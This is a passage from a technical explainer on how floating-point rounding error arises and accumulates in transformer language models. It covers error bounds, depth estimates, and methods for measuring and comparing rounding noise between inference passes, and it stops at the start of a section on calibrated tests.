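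Errors with random signs grow much more slowly, because a sum of n independent errors with mean zero typically has a size proportional to √n. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, turned this old rule of thumb into a theorem. If the rounding errors are independent and have mean zero, then γₙ can give way to

exp(λ√n u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1, which is about λ√n u,

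with a probability of at least 1 − 2n exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). The number λ is a safety margin. The theorem needs a λ of about 6 or more to guarantee a high probability, but in practice the bound nearly always holds with λ = 1. It failed once in 5,000 fp32 dot products of random numbers between 0 and 1.

The table takes n = 4,096, the length of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, and leaves out cancellation.

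| Source of error | Worst case | Probable size |
|---|---|---|
| Running total in bf16 | No bound, because nu = 16 | 0.25 |
| Running total in fp32 | 0.00024 | 0.000004 |
| One final rounding to bf16 | 0.0039 | 0.0016 |

If the running total is kept in bf16, the condition nu < 1 fails and the worst-case formula does not apply. If the total is kept in fp32, as is usual, the final rounding to bf16 is about 400 times the probable error of the summation. The summation error becomes as large as the rounding error only if the condition number of the sum reaches about 400. For terms of equal size with random signs, the condition number is around √n, or 64. *LAMP* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists a constant of 1 instead of n for multiplication with a high-precision total. *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* (Higham and Mary) proves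 still smaller bounds for data whose mean is close to zero.

The probabilistic estimate can fail badly when errors are not random. Suppose a program adds 4,096 ones in bf16, one at a time. The total climbs to 256 and stays there, because 257 is halfway between the adjacent bf16 values 256 and 258, and the tie rounds to 256. The error is 94%, but the estimate √n u is only 25%. Higham and Mary explain that the total in a long sum of positive numbers eventually becomes so large that most additions round down, and that adding identical numbers can repeat the same error many times.

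Rounding errors inside attention can also fall mostly in the same direction. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses a sum of large negative terms and many tiny ones. The tiny terms break what would otherwise be rounding ties, mostly towards a more negative result. In one example, a single addition produced −4.71875, which was too low by 0.0148, close to the largest possible error of 0.0156 for a result of that size.

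Still, the random model works well for ordinary kernels. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) uses a weaker form of it to set limits for the outputs of 13 GPU operations. This form assumes only that each error averages zero given the earlier ones. In the main tests, correct kernels stayed within the limits in all 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs.

### From one operation to a whole layer

A general rule connects the error that enters an operation to the error that leaves it. Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, split the output error into an inherited part and a new rounding. In relative terms, and ignoring products of small errors,

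output error ≤ κ × input error + u.

The condition number κ of an operation f is the largest factor by which f can magnify a small relative change in its input. If f magnifies small absolute changes near x by at most a factor of L, then κ = L‖x‖/‖f(x)‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.

In residual addition, a layer adds an update F(h) to the hidden state h. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that updates in the 22-layer TinyLlama were on average about 5% as long as the hidden state. A 1% error in the update therefore changes the sum by only about 0.05%. Rounding the sum to bf16 typically changes the whole vector by 0.16%, so this rounding usually matters more than errors inside the update.

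The number of roundings inside a layer depends on the software. In the Qwen models examined in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026), separate kernels round the residual sum to bf16 before normalising it. A fused kernel, which combines several operations, normalises the unrounded fp32 sum but stores a bf16 copy for the next addition. Both versions therefore round the residual stream once per addition. Fused kernels also skip some roundings in the position encoding and the feed-forward network. When Ke and colleagues moved the roundings in one program to match another's in all these places, the divergence between the programs' token probabilities fell by 9% to 26% in three models.

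RMSNorm, the normalisation used in most current models, divides a vector by its root mean square. This has a condition number of 1 for the vector as a whole, because rescaling changes the vector and its error by the same factor. For individual entries, the formula in *LAMP* gives a condition number of at most 2. The learned scale factors applied next can increase the relative error if the error is concentrated in the entries they enlarge.

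The older LayerNorm is less stable because it first subtracts the mean. *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the relative error of an entry becomes very large when the entry is close to the mean. If the mean is 99.9, rounding an entry near 100 to bf16 can move it by 0.25, more than twice the gap between 100 and the mean.

**Softmax.** Attention uses softmax to turn scores into weights. An absolute error Δ in one score multiplies that token's weight, before normalisation, by about 1 + Δ. High scores are therefore risky, since their absolute rounding errors are larger. From the condition number in *LAMP*, a relative error δ in a score y with weight z changes the weights by a total of

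2z(1 − z)|y|δ.

An attention head is much more sensitive to rounding error when it splits its weight evenly between tokens than when it puts nearly all of it on one. For example, if a score of 20 has an error of one bf16 unit roundoff, the attention weights change by a total of 0.039 when two tokens share the attention equally, but by only 0.0015 when one token has 99% of the weight.

Few attention scores are highly sensitive to rounding error. Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues simulated GPT-2 XL with attention scores summed in bf16, then used a formula to choose 0.9% of the scores and recomputed only those in fp32. This brought the model's outputs as close to the fp32 reference as summing every score with three more mantissa bits did. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores had no effect.

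In the feed-forward network, multiplying an input x by a matrix A has condition number ‖A‖‖x‖/‖Ax‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch any vector. This number is large when A can stretch the error much more than it stretches x. Many models also multiply two intermediate vectors entry by entry, which adds their relative errors. The activation function SiLU, y/(1 + e⁻ʸ), has a condition number of about 1 at y = 5 and about 4 at y = −5. The larger value matters little because SiLU's output at −5 is only −0.03.

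### Estimating the error after 32 layers

The residual additions give a simple estimate for the whole network. Between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, neighbouring numbers are 2u × 2ᵉ apart. If exact values are equally likely to fall anywhere in a gap, the root-mean-square rounding error is the gap divided by √12, or 0.58u × 2ᵉ. If the numbers themselves are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their root mean square is about 1.47 × 2ᵉ. The typical relative error is the ratio of the two, about 0.4u per rounding.

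A model with 32 layers performs 64 residual additions, two per layer. Independent errors add like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so one pass accumulates

√64 × 0.4u = 3.2u.

If the two passes have independent errors, the expected relative difference between them is √2 times this, or 4.5u. The inputs are rough, so "roughly 4u" is a fair reading. At 4.5u, the difference is 0.018 in bf16, 0.0022 in fp16 and 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ in fp32. The fp32 figure is probably too low, because in fp32 the running totals are no more precise than the stored results, so summation error counts too.

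The estimate rests on five assumptions.

- Rounding the residual stream dominates, and errors inside the updates are small by comparison.
- The 64 errors are independent and average zero. If they all pointed the same way, one pass would accumulate 26u instead of 3.2u.
- Later layers neither magnify nor shrink the relative size of earlier errors.
- The two passes make unrelated errors. This is too pessimistic for the first few layers if only the reduction order differs, because most entries still round to the same number in both passes.
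- Exact values are spread evenly between neighbouring bf16 numbers.

Ke and colleagues' measurements contradict the last assumption for residual sums. A statistic that is zero for an even spread was between 0.44 and 0.47 for these sums, but below 0.001 for the outputs of matrix multiplications, attention and normalisation. One reason is that both terms of a residual sum are often bf16 numbers. Two bf16 numbers between 1 and 2 are multiples of 1/128, but their sum lies between 2 and 4, where bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/64. About half the sums are therefore exact, and the rest fall midway between two bf16 numbers, where the rounding error is largest. The root-mean-square error is then 1.2 times the value for an even spread. In other cases the error could be smaller, so this assumption probably shifts the estimate only modestly.

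The third assumption matters far more. In the next table, each layer multiplies the errors from earlier layers by a fixed factor, and everything else stays the same.

| Magnification per layer | Difference after 32 layers | In bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.5u | 0.018 |
| 1.05 | 12u | 0.045 |
| 1.10 | 37u | 0.14 |
| 1.20 | 410u | 1.6 |

At 1.2, rounding error would exceed the hidden state itself, and bf16 models would not work.

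We can check the estimate against measurements by Du and colleagues, who compared the final hidden states of two passes run either in different formats or with batch sizes of 1 and 8. When one pass runs in fp16 and the other in bf16, the fp16 errors are eight times smaller, so the estimate needs no factor of √2.

| Comparison | Layers | Estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, bf16 against fp16 | 22 | 0.010 | 0.0105 |
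| TinyLlama, batch of 1 against 8 | 22 | 0.015 | 0.0127 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, bf16 against fp16 | 36 | 0.013 | 0.0219 |

The estimate matches TinyLlama more closely than one would expect from such a crude calculation. It does not account for the fact that changing the format also rounds the stored weights differently, and the batch-size row assumes that both passes ran in bf16. For Qwen the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.7, but the order of magnitude is right in all three cases.

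Du and colleagues' formula predicts 0.004 for the first comparison, which is too low by a factor of 2.6. It assumes that rounding affects only each layer's small update, so it omits the rounding of the full sum. Including that rounding is enough to explain the difference for TinyLlama.

### Why worst-case bounds grow exponentially

A residual addition turns an existing error E into E plus the change E causes in the update. If the update stretches errors by at most a factor ρ, the new error can be up to 1 + ρ times as long as the old one. A worst-case analysis assumes this maximum growth at every addition, so the factors multiply. With ρ = 0.5 at each of 64 additions, the product is 1.5⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹¹.

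Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for transformers with a single attention head per layer. When all L layers are identical, it grows like

(1 + 4√d × a × c)ᴸ,

where d is the length of the hidden state, a measures the size of the query and key matrices, and c is the condition number of their product. Even with a = c = 1 and d = 4,096, the factor is 257 per layer, and 32 layers give about 10⁷⁷. The paper itself calls the base of the exponent a generous overestimate. *LAMP*, from some of the same researchers, notes that exponential growth is the usual result of applying this type of analysis to deep networks.

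Rounding error would reach the bound only if every error pointed in the direction that later layers stretch most, and if each stretched error also pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. A random error in 4,096 dimensions typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction.

The same paper simulated transformers of 40 identical layers with random weights and hidden states of 20 numbers. Over 5,000 trials, the mean relative error grew almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude smaller because rare trials with huge errors dominated the mean. The networks were tiny and untrained, so the growth rates are weak evidence of how fast error grows in real models. The gap between mean and median is a good reason to report the distribution of rounding differences as well as their average.

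Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, makes the analysis specific to each layer. To first order, the relative error of the final hidden state is at most

u × Σₗ (Mₗ/‖X‖) × (1 + ρₗ₊₁)(1 + ρₗ₊₂) … (1 + ρ_L).

Mₗ measures the errors that arise in layer l, from attention, normalisation and everything else, and ‖X‖ is the length of the final hidden state. The product accounts for how those errors propagate through the remaining layers. In theory, then, an early error should matter more than an equally large late one, and the total should vary with the text, because Mₗ and ρₗ depend on the hidden states.

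Baek tested a practical version of the theory on GPT-2 in 18 runs, with bf16 and fp16, three text lengths and three random seeds. The predicted error correlated with the actual difference from an fp32 pass in every run, with an average correlation of 0.37. Without the product that carries errors forward, the average fell to 0.21. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between texts. Baek also replaced one layer at a time with its fp32 version to see which layers contributed most to the error. On average, the theory identified about half of the top three. It can suggest which layers to check for fragility, but it is not accurate enough to set a threshold for rounding noise.

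### What happens to a tiny perturbation

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, reached a more alarming conclusion. They changed a model's input embedding x, the vector that enters the first layer, by a small distance ε in a chosen direction v. They then measured

D = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖/ε,

where f(x) is the final hidden state. The main experiments ran Llama-3.1-8B in fp32 on GPUs, with 100 prompts from each of two datasets. A smaller set ran GPT-OSS-20B on a CPU.

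The directions were singular vectors of the network's derivative at x. They are perpendicular to each other, and each has a singular value, which is the factor by which the exact function stretches a very small step in that direction. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the singular values ranged from 615 to almost zero. D would approach the singular value as ε shrinks if the arithmetic were exact, but the researchers found three regimes in floating point.

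| Regime | Perturbation | Effect on the final hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Below a threshold of around 10⁻¹⁰ | No bit changes |
| Chaotic | Just above the threshold | D is very large and almost the same in all directions |
| Signal-dominated | Large, for example 0.1 | D follows the singular values |

Across all 4,096 singular vectors, the threshold averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹, with a standard deviation of 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and showed no relation to the singular values. The same pattern appeared at larger perturbations in bf16 and at smaller ones in fp64.

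The researchers also moved the embedding along a line in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step. For Llama, the median ratio was zero because most steps didn't change the output, but a few caused sudden jumps that raised the mean to 3.8 million on one dataset and 8.8 million on the other.

A single measurement in the most sensitive direction gave a D of more than 900, although the exact function can't stretch a very small step by a factor of more than 615. Averaging over 100 slightly shifted starting points reduced D to about 600, which recovered the exact function's behaviour. Islam and colleagues attribute this to non-deterministic rounding, but it happens because each shift produces a different set of rounding errors.

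### Is rounding in a transformer chaotic?

Values of D in the millions seem to conflict with measurements of ordinary prefill mostly because the two results use different units. In those measurements, the relative difference between passes grows by a factor of only about 1.01 per layer.

D is the change in the output divided by the size of the perturbation, ε, which can be as small as the experimenter likes. Suppose the final hidden state has a length of 100, and any perturbation large enough to survive rounding moves it by 0.0001. The relative difference is 10⁻⁶, or about 17u in fp32. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰, D is a million. If ε is ten times larger, the output may move by the same amount, in which case D falls to 100,000. The large values of D reflect how small the perturbation was compared with the rounding noise it set off.

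D also compares absolute lengths, so if the final hidden state is 100 times as long as the embedding, a perturbation whose relative size stays the same has a D of 100.

The growth through the layers is real, but it has a ceiling. Consider an intermediate value that shifts by a small amount t, where the gap between neighbouring numbers is g. The shift changes the rounded result only if it crosses a rounding boundary, which has a probability of about t/g. The result then moves by a whole gap. The root-mean-square difference after rounding is therefore

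√((t/g) × g²) = √(tg),

which is much larger than t. A shift of 0.0001 gaps becomes a typical difference of 0.01 gaps. The next matrix multiplication spreads this difference over all entries, and if it leaves the size roughly unchanged, the next rounding raises it to 0.1 gaps and the one after to about 0.3. Within a few roundings the difference is close to the size of ordinary rounding error, and this mechanism stops enlarging it.

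The same argument explains why tiny perturbations either vanish or grow quickly. If 4,096 entries each shift by 0.00001 of the gap between adjacent floating-point values, an average of 0.04 entries round differently, so most of these perturbations vanish. Whether an entry crosses a rounding boundary depends on the sizes of the shift and the gap, which would explain why the threshold is unrelated to the singular values.

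The two kinds of experiment therefore start with differences of different sizes. Islam and colleagues start with a difference far below ordinary rounding error, and it rises steeply towards that level. Two prefill passes with different kernels make different rounding errors from the first layer onwards, so their difference starts near that level and the curve is almost flat. Even in the simple model behind the 4u estimate, where no layer magnifies an earlier error, a relative perturbation of 10⁻¹⁰ in fp32 would end up about 2,700 times larger.

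One result fits this explanation less well. Llama's final hidden state moved by at most 0.0001 on one dataset but by up to 0.0146 on the other. For a state of length 100, the second figure would be about 2,400u, hundreds of times the depth estimate. Islam and colleagues don't analyse this case, so its cause is unknown, but some prompts may magnify rounding errors far more than most, as rare trials did in the simulation of random transformers. An experimenter who measures rounding noise on only a few texts could easily miss such prompts.

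## How is the rounding noise of a real model measured, and how large is it?

Real models partly violate the assumptions behind the depth estimate, so an experimenter needs to measure the noise floor, which is the distribution of differences between passes that would be equal in exact arithmetic. In Khatri's measurements, changing the batch size typically moved a hidden state by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length in bf16, about 0.15% in fp16 and less than 0.0001% in fp32.

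### Producing passes that differ only in rounding

| Method | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Change the batch size | Differences between kernels the model really uses | Errors common to all batch sizes |
| Change the padding | The same, plus the effect of text length on the kernels | Errors common to all lengths. Invalid if padding shifts learned positions |
| Change the kernel or GPU | Other reduction orders and chip arithmetic | Errors common to both set-ups |
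| Randomise the rounding | Sensitivity to rounding in every operation the tool reaches | The particular errors of real GPU kernels |
| Compare with fp32 or fp64 | The whole rounding error of one pass | How much of that error two passes share |

**Changing the batch size** is the easiest method, but it sometimes has no effect, as with Khatri's Llama and Qwen models in fp32 at the end of the prompt. When the same models generated text, almost none of their hidden states stayed bit-identical across batch sizes, and the typical difference was 7 × 10⁻⁷, or about 12u. The zeros at the prompt therefore show only that the kernels added in the same order at every batch size tested. An experimenter who gets zero should try other batch sizes or another method before concluding that the noise floor is zero.

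**Padding.** Adding filler tokens to the left of a text changes the matrix shapes and often the kernels. It can also change the input if the program numbers positions by column in the padded array. A text of L tokens in an array of width T then gets positions T − L to T − 1, so a 20-token text gets positions 44 to 63 at width 64, but 108 to 127 at width 128. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so the two passes start from different numbers.

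Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested whether padding and batch size change the labels that text classifiers predict. With GPT-2 models, changing the padded width changed the label in about one in five comparisons, but changing the batch size in fp32 changed none. The padding effect disappeared when they numbered the real tokens from zero. Labels also stayed the same in a left-padded Qwen3 model, which uses rotary positions.

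A padding fault can look like random variation. In *Bug Report*, a user of a model on Hugging Face reports that adding seven filler tokens before a prompt with an image turned a normal reply into a caption. The fault reproduced to the last bit in two versions of the library, and text-only prompts did not trigger it. Testing several padding lengths helps distinguish such a fault from rounding noise, which should have a similar size at all of them.

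**Kernel or GPU.** When two GPU types disagreed in the fp32 matrix multiplications of Cooper and colleagues, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, and the largest difference was between 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's scale. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) built an fp32 error profile for each operation of a model from runs on four GPU types. In transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. Such a profile shows where the noise arises but not how it accumulates across layers.

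Runs on different machines can easily differ in something besides the hardware. Llama-3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so Cooper and colleagues got different prompts when a set of runs passed midnight. As a result, hardware appeared to change the output for up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have agreed. Generated text is also too coarse a measure of noise. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), one model gave different logits on three inference systems, but the predicted token changed on only one.

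Monte Carlo arithmetic replaces ordinary rounding with random rounding and repeats the computation, so that the spread of the results shows how sensitive the computation is to rounding. The spread depends on the rule for choosing how to round. If g is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and the exact result is equally likely to lie anywhere in that gap, a short calculation gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two random roundings of a single operation.

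| Rule | Typical difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding, with unrelated errors in the two passes | 0.41g |
| Stochastic rounding: up or down, the nearer neighbour being more likely | 0.58g |
| Up or down with equal probability | 0.71g |
| Up-down rounding: to the nearest number, then one gap up or down | 1.41g |

The last rule exaggerates the noise of one operation by a factor of about 3.5, which could make a real difference look like rounding. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) offers both stochastic and up-down rounding, and up-down rounding generally produced more variation in the paper's tests. The paper also applies the tool to WavLM, a speech model, in fp32, which holds about seven significant digits. The class probabilities kept only about four digits, but the accuracy scores kept six because picking the most probable class hides small changes.

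*Fuzzy PyTorch* runs only on CPUs, replaces the linear algebra library with its own build, and does not perturb exponentials or logarithms. Like other stochastic methods, it typically needs ten or more runs for a stable estimate. It measures the model's general sensitivity to rounding, which may differ from the noise between two particular GPU kernels.

The noisefloat tool also works on GPUs. Chen (2026), in *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators*, describes how it carries three copies of each number through one pass and rounds each copy up or down at random. The estimated number of reliable decimal digits is

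log₁₀(√s × |mean| / (τ × standard deviation)),

where s is the number of copies and τ comes from Student's t distribution (4.30 for three copies at 95% confidence). If the copies are 1.000, 1.002 and 1.004, the estimate is 2.3 digits. The large value of τ reflects how little three copies reveal about the spread.

noisefloat does not randomise the additions inside a matrix multiplication. It perturbs the inputs if the three copies are too close together, calls the ordinary kernel on each copy, and randomly rounds the output. For a bf16 model with fp32 running totals this loses little, since the final rounding dominates. The gap matters more in fp32, and in fused kernels that round to 16 bits internally.

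The distance between a bf16 pass and an fp32 reference pass with the same stored weights is close to the full rounding error of the bf16 pass. However, Nvidia GPUs often perform nominal fp32 multiplications in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to fp16's precision. If TF32's errors were as large as those of an fp16 pass, using it for the reference would inflate measured bf16 noise by only about 1%, but measured fp16 noise by about 40%. Cooper and colleagues warn that PyTorch's TF32 setting does not affect kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, so the experimenter must turn TF32 off there separately.

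### What did Khatri measure?

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, bf16 and fp16. The texts were film-review sentences, SMS messages and TruthfulQA questions, all left-padded to 128 tokens. Khatri recorded hidden states after the third layer and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the depth, for the last prompt token and three generated tokens. The results below are for the last prompt token, because the generated tokens can differ between runs.

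Most runs used an L4 GPU, but the two larger models did not fit on it in fp32, so their fp32 runs used an A100. Comparing fp32 with a 16-bit format for these models therefore also changes the GPU, and an asterisk marks these comparisons. Each figure is a median relative difference over layers, datasets and pairs of runs.

| Model and format | Batch size changed | In units of u | Compared with fp32 | In units of u |
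|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bf16 | 0.013 | 3.3 | 0.010* | 2.6 |
| Qwen, bf16 | 0.010 | 2.6 | 0.0085* | 2.2 |
| Gemma, bf16 | 0.0049 | 1.3 | 0.0044 | 1.1 |
| Llama, fp16 | 0.0017 | 3.5 | 0.0016* | 3.3 |
| Qwen, fp16 | 0.0013 | 2.7 | 0.0011* | 2.3 |
| Gemma, fp32 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.1 | – | – |
| Llama and Qwen, fp32 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The noise is 7.8 times larger in bf16 than in fp16 for Llama and 7.7 times larger for Qwen. Rounding error should be eight times larger in bf16, because fp16 has three more mantissa bits. These comparisons involve no change of GPU, so they are the strongest evidence in the study that the differences are rounding error. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a later version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, reports a similar gap in the models' outputs, where the spread of the top token's probability across set-ups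 is typically about seven times larger in bf16.

Gemma's noise is 8.1u in fp32 but only 1.3u in bf16, because in fp32 summation error also contributes noticeably. Multiplying its bf16 noise floor by the ratio of the two unit roundoffs would therefore underestimate its fp32 noise by a factor of about six.

The change of GPU probably has little effect on the starred figures. The fp32 differences between GPU types that Cooper and colleagues found were thousands of times smaller than the bf16 noise, although this argument would be weaker if either GPU used TF32. Khatri is more cautious and relies only on Gemma, where the margin is 11%, to conclude that changing the batch size moves a bf16 hidden state at least as far as converting from fp32 does.

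Noise grew slowly with depth, by a median factor of 1.01 per layer. Deeper layers were 1.6 times as noisy as the third, with a range from 1.1 to 6.4. Independent errors of equal relative size would make Llama's later recorded layers 2.3 to 3.3 times as noisy. The median of that estimate across the four recorded depths is 3.6u, close to the measured 3.3u and 3.5u. The agreement is partly luck, because the estimate grows too steeply with depth. Measured noise may grow more slowly because the hidden state's norm increases in later layers, which makes early errors smaller relative to it.

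Individual differences also vary widely around the medians. After the third layer in bf16, they ranged from about 0.001 to 0.03 (0.3u to 8u), apart from 24 that were exactly zero. Neither the length of the text nor the length of the hidden state explained much of this variation. A difference of 6u at one position can therefore be ordinary noise even in a model whose median difference is 3u.

### Are different batch sizes independent draws?

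If a larger batch pushed the hidden states steadily in one direction, the distance between batch sizes 4 and 16 would be the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. If the errors at different batch sizes were unrelated, all three distances would be about equal. Khatri tested both predictions on 224 sets of three distances in bf16 and fp16, and equal distances fitted better in every set. At the prompt, the typical error was 1.5% for the equal-distance prediction and 50% for the sum.

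This rules out a steady drift, but not an error that all three passes share, because a shared error cancels in every difference. The fp32 comparison can reveal one. If two passes each have an error of length r, and their errors have correlation ρ, the typical distance between the passes is

r√(2(1 − ρ)).

If the errors are independent, this is 1.41r. Gemma's medians give a ratio of 4.9/4.4, or 1.11, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4. The medians for Llama and Qwen give about 0.2 and 0.3. These values are rough because they come from ratios of medians. Some shared error is plausible, though, since many entries in the first layers round to the same number at any batch size.

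A noise floor measured by changing the batch size can therefore be slightly too low for passes that share less error, such as passes run on different software. For Gemma, fully independent errors would raise the floor from 0.0049 to 0.0062.

### Is the noise structured?

*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* seems to contradict the idea that the noise in each output is an independent draw. The experiment multiplied a random vector of 512 numbers by a random matrix to get 1,024 outputs, once with the vector alone and once with it in a batch of 16. From 10,000 trials, the paper estimated the covariance matrix of the differences between the two results. Covariances between different outputs made up 9% of the sum of the matrix's absolute values in bf16 and 47% in fp16, and the paper concludes that the noise is correlated.

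The conclusion doesn't follow, because the paper compares these shares with zero. Covariances estimated from a finite sample are never exactly zero, and there are 1,023 of them for every variance. With 10,000 trials, independent Gaussian noise would have an off-diagonal share of about 89%, far above the measured shares.

Rare errors would explain the low shares. Most outputs probably agree exactly, since the kernels keep their totals in fp32. If independent errors move a small fraction of outputs by one gap each, the expected share is 9% when one output in 16,000 changes and 47% when one in 1,200 does. Combined with the noise levels in the paper, these fractions imply that each change is about 0.15 in bf16 and 0.019 in fp16. The bf16 change is eight times larger, which matches the ratio of the gaps in the two formats. Independent errors could therefore account for the published figures, though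 this does not prove that the errors were independent.

The paper's other argument is that the highest output never changed in 10,000 trials, although a Gaussian model predicted changes in 1.36% of bf16 trials. Rare errors also explain this, because if one output in 16,000 has an error, one of the top two is affected in only about one trial in 8,000.

Khatri's data contain better evidence that the noise has structure, because it varied most along the directions in which the hidden states varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Rounding error should behave this way, since it is proportional to the size of the numbers. Adding equal, independent noise to every entry is therefore a poor imitation of rounding.

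Rounding errors can be correlated across the entries of one result and still be independent from one pass to the next. The matrix experiment tested whether errors are related across entries, and Khatri's distance test tested whether they are related across passes. If each pass moved the hidden state by a random amount along one fixed line, the errors in its entries would be perfectly correlated, but the passes would still be independent. It is therefore better to compare whole hidden states from measured passes than to simulate the noise entry by entry.

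### What a few very large coordinates do

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that a handful of hidden-state entries are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical entry, and that these are concentrated at one token position and are much the same for every input. The maximum varies by model, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) puts it at around 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B.

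Because a vector's length depends on the squares of its entries, one very large coordinate can almost entirely determine the relative difference. For example, if a bf16 hidden state has one coordinate of 8,000 and 4,096 ordinary entries of about 1, the ordinary entries have a combined length of about 64.

| Change between the passes | Relative difference | Without the large coordinate |
|---|---|---|
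| Ordinary entries move by 0.02 | 0.04u | 5u |
| The same, and the large coordinate moves by one gap (32) | 1.0u | 5u |
| Ordinary entries move by 0.2 | 0.4u | 51u |

Every ordinary entry changes by 20% in the third row, yet the relative difference is smaller than in the second row, where a single rounding of the large coordinate produces nearly all of the difference. A norm-based test could therefore miss the 20% change and report the rounding.

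Cosine similarity has the same weakness. Two hidden states that share the coordinate of 8,000 but are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of 0.9999. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses a simplified model of this effect to explain why unusual tokens from different images look similar. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few coordinates of up to 3,000 dominate several standard similarity measures in GPT-2.

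Large coordinates may explain why Gemma's relative difference between batch sizes was less than half of Llama's, even though its typical entry differed by four bf16 steps, against three for Llama. Adding anything smaller than 16 to a bf16 value of 8,000 leaves it unchanged, so two passes can keep the same large value through many layers while their other entries drift apart. Khatri did not test this explanation.

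A simple remedy is to calculate the relative difference both with and without the largest coordinates, choosing those coordinates on separate texts so that the choice does not depend on the difference being tested. The median number of ULPs between corresponding entries is also useful because a few huge entries barely affect it. The mean number of ULPs is not a useful measure because tiny entries can distort it. For example, 0.001 and −0.001 are about 30,000 bf16 steps apart.

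### When fp16 overflows

Coordinates above 65,504 don't fit in fp16. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, found that coordinates in Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters exceed this limit and become infinite. Normalisation then divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN, and attention can spread the NaN to every later token. The bf16 format has enough range to avoid this overflow.

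When Khatri ran Gemma in fp16, the hidden states were NaN from the middle of the network onwards, but those after the third layer were still finite at the end of the prompt. The next-token scores were also NaN and gave no meaningful basis for choosing tokens, so even the finite third-layer states of the generated text were useless. Khatri discarded every comparison involving these runs. An experimenter who had recorded only the third layer could have missed the failure and reported a plausible-looking noise floor.

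The workaround in Unsloth's *gemma 3 how to run and fine tune* keeps the activations in bf16, multiplies matrices in fp16 and runs normalisation in fp32. Because the hidden states are stored in bf16, their rounding noise should be compared with u for bf16 rather than fp16.

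## How is a difference compared with rounding error, and what ratio counts as large?

The simplest comparison is the noise ratio, the observed difference divided by the typical difference that rounding causes. No single ratio counts as large everywhere, because rounding noise varies between texts, layers and positions. An experimenter therefore ranks the observed difference among rounding-only differences from the same place in the network to get a p-value, and uses the ratio to describe the size of the difference.

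### Four ways to measure a difference

Let h and h′ be the hidden states of one token in two passes, and let

d = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

be their relative difference. Four statistics are in common use.

- **Units of u:** d/u. This needs no noise measurements and allows a rough comparison between number formats.
- **Noise ratio:** d / median(d₁, …, d_m), where d₁ to d_m are relative differences between passes that differ only in rounding, at the same layer and position.
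- **ULP distance:** the number of floating-point steps between hᵢ and h′ᵢ for each coordinate i, usually summarised by the median.
- **Cosine distance:** 1 − (h · h′)/(‖h‖‖h′‖), which depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

They can differ greatly. For example, suppose that h is the bf16 vector (100, 1, −1, 0.5) and that rounding alone typically gives a relative difference of 0.005.

| Change | d/u | Noise ratio | Median ULPs | Cosine distance |
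|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 becomes 100.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 becomes 1.25 and −1 becomes −0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 16 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Every entry doubles | 256 | 200 | 128 | 0 |

In the first row, the largest entry moves by a single bf16 step. In the second, two entries change by a quarter of their size, yet the noise ratio is lower because the large entry accounts for most of the vector's length. Doubling the vector leaves its direction unchanged, so the cosine distance is zero.

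Cosine distance shrinks with the square of the difference. If h′ − h is perpendicular to h, the cosine distance is about d²/2, where d is the length of h′ − h divided by the length of h. Typical bf16 noise of d = 0.01 gives a cosine distance of 0.00005, and typical fp32 noise of d = 5 × 10⁻⁷ gives about 10⁻¹³. A program that calculates the cosine in fp32 cannot distinguish the fp32 value from zero. When Khatri compared generated text in fp32 at different batch sizes, the cosine similarity rounded to 1.000, although almost none of the vectors were bitwise identical.

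At a single position, d, d/u and the noise ratio differ only by a constant factor, so they give the same p-value. The choice matters when an experimenter compares positions, layers or formats. The noise ratio is the best of the three for those comparisons because it accounts for local differences in noise. The median ULP distance is a good second statistic because it detects changes like the one in the second row.

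### A calibrated test

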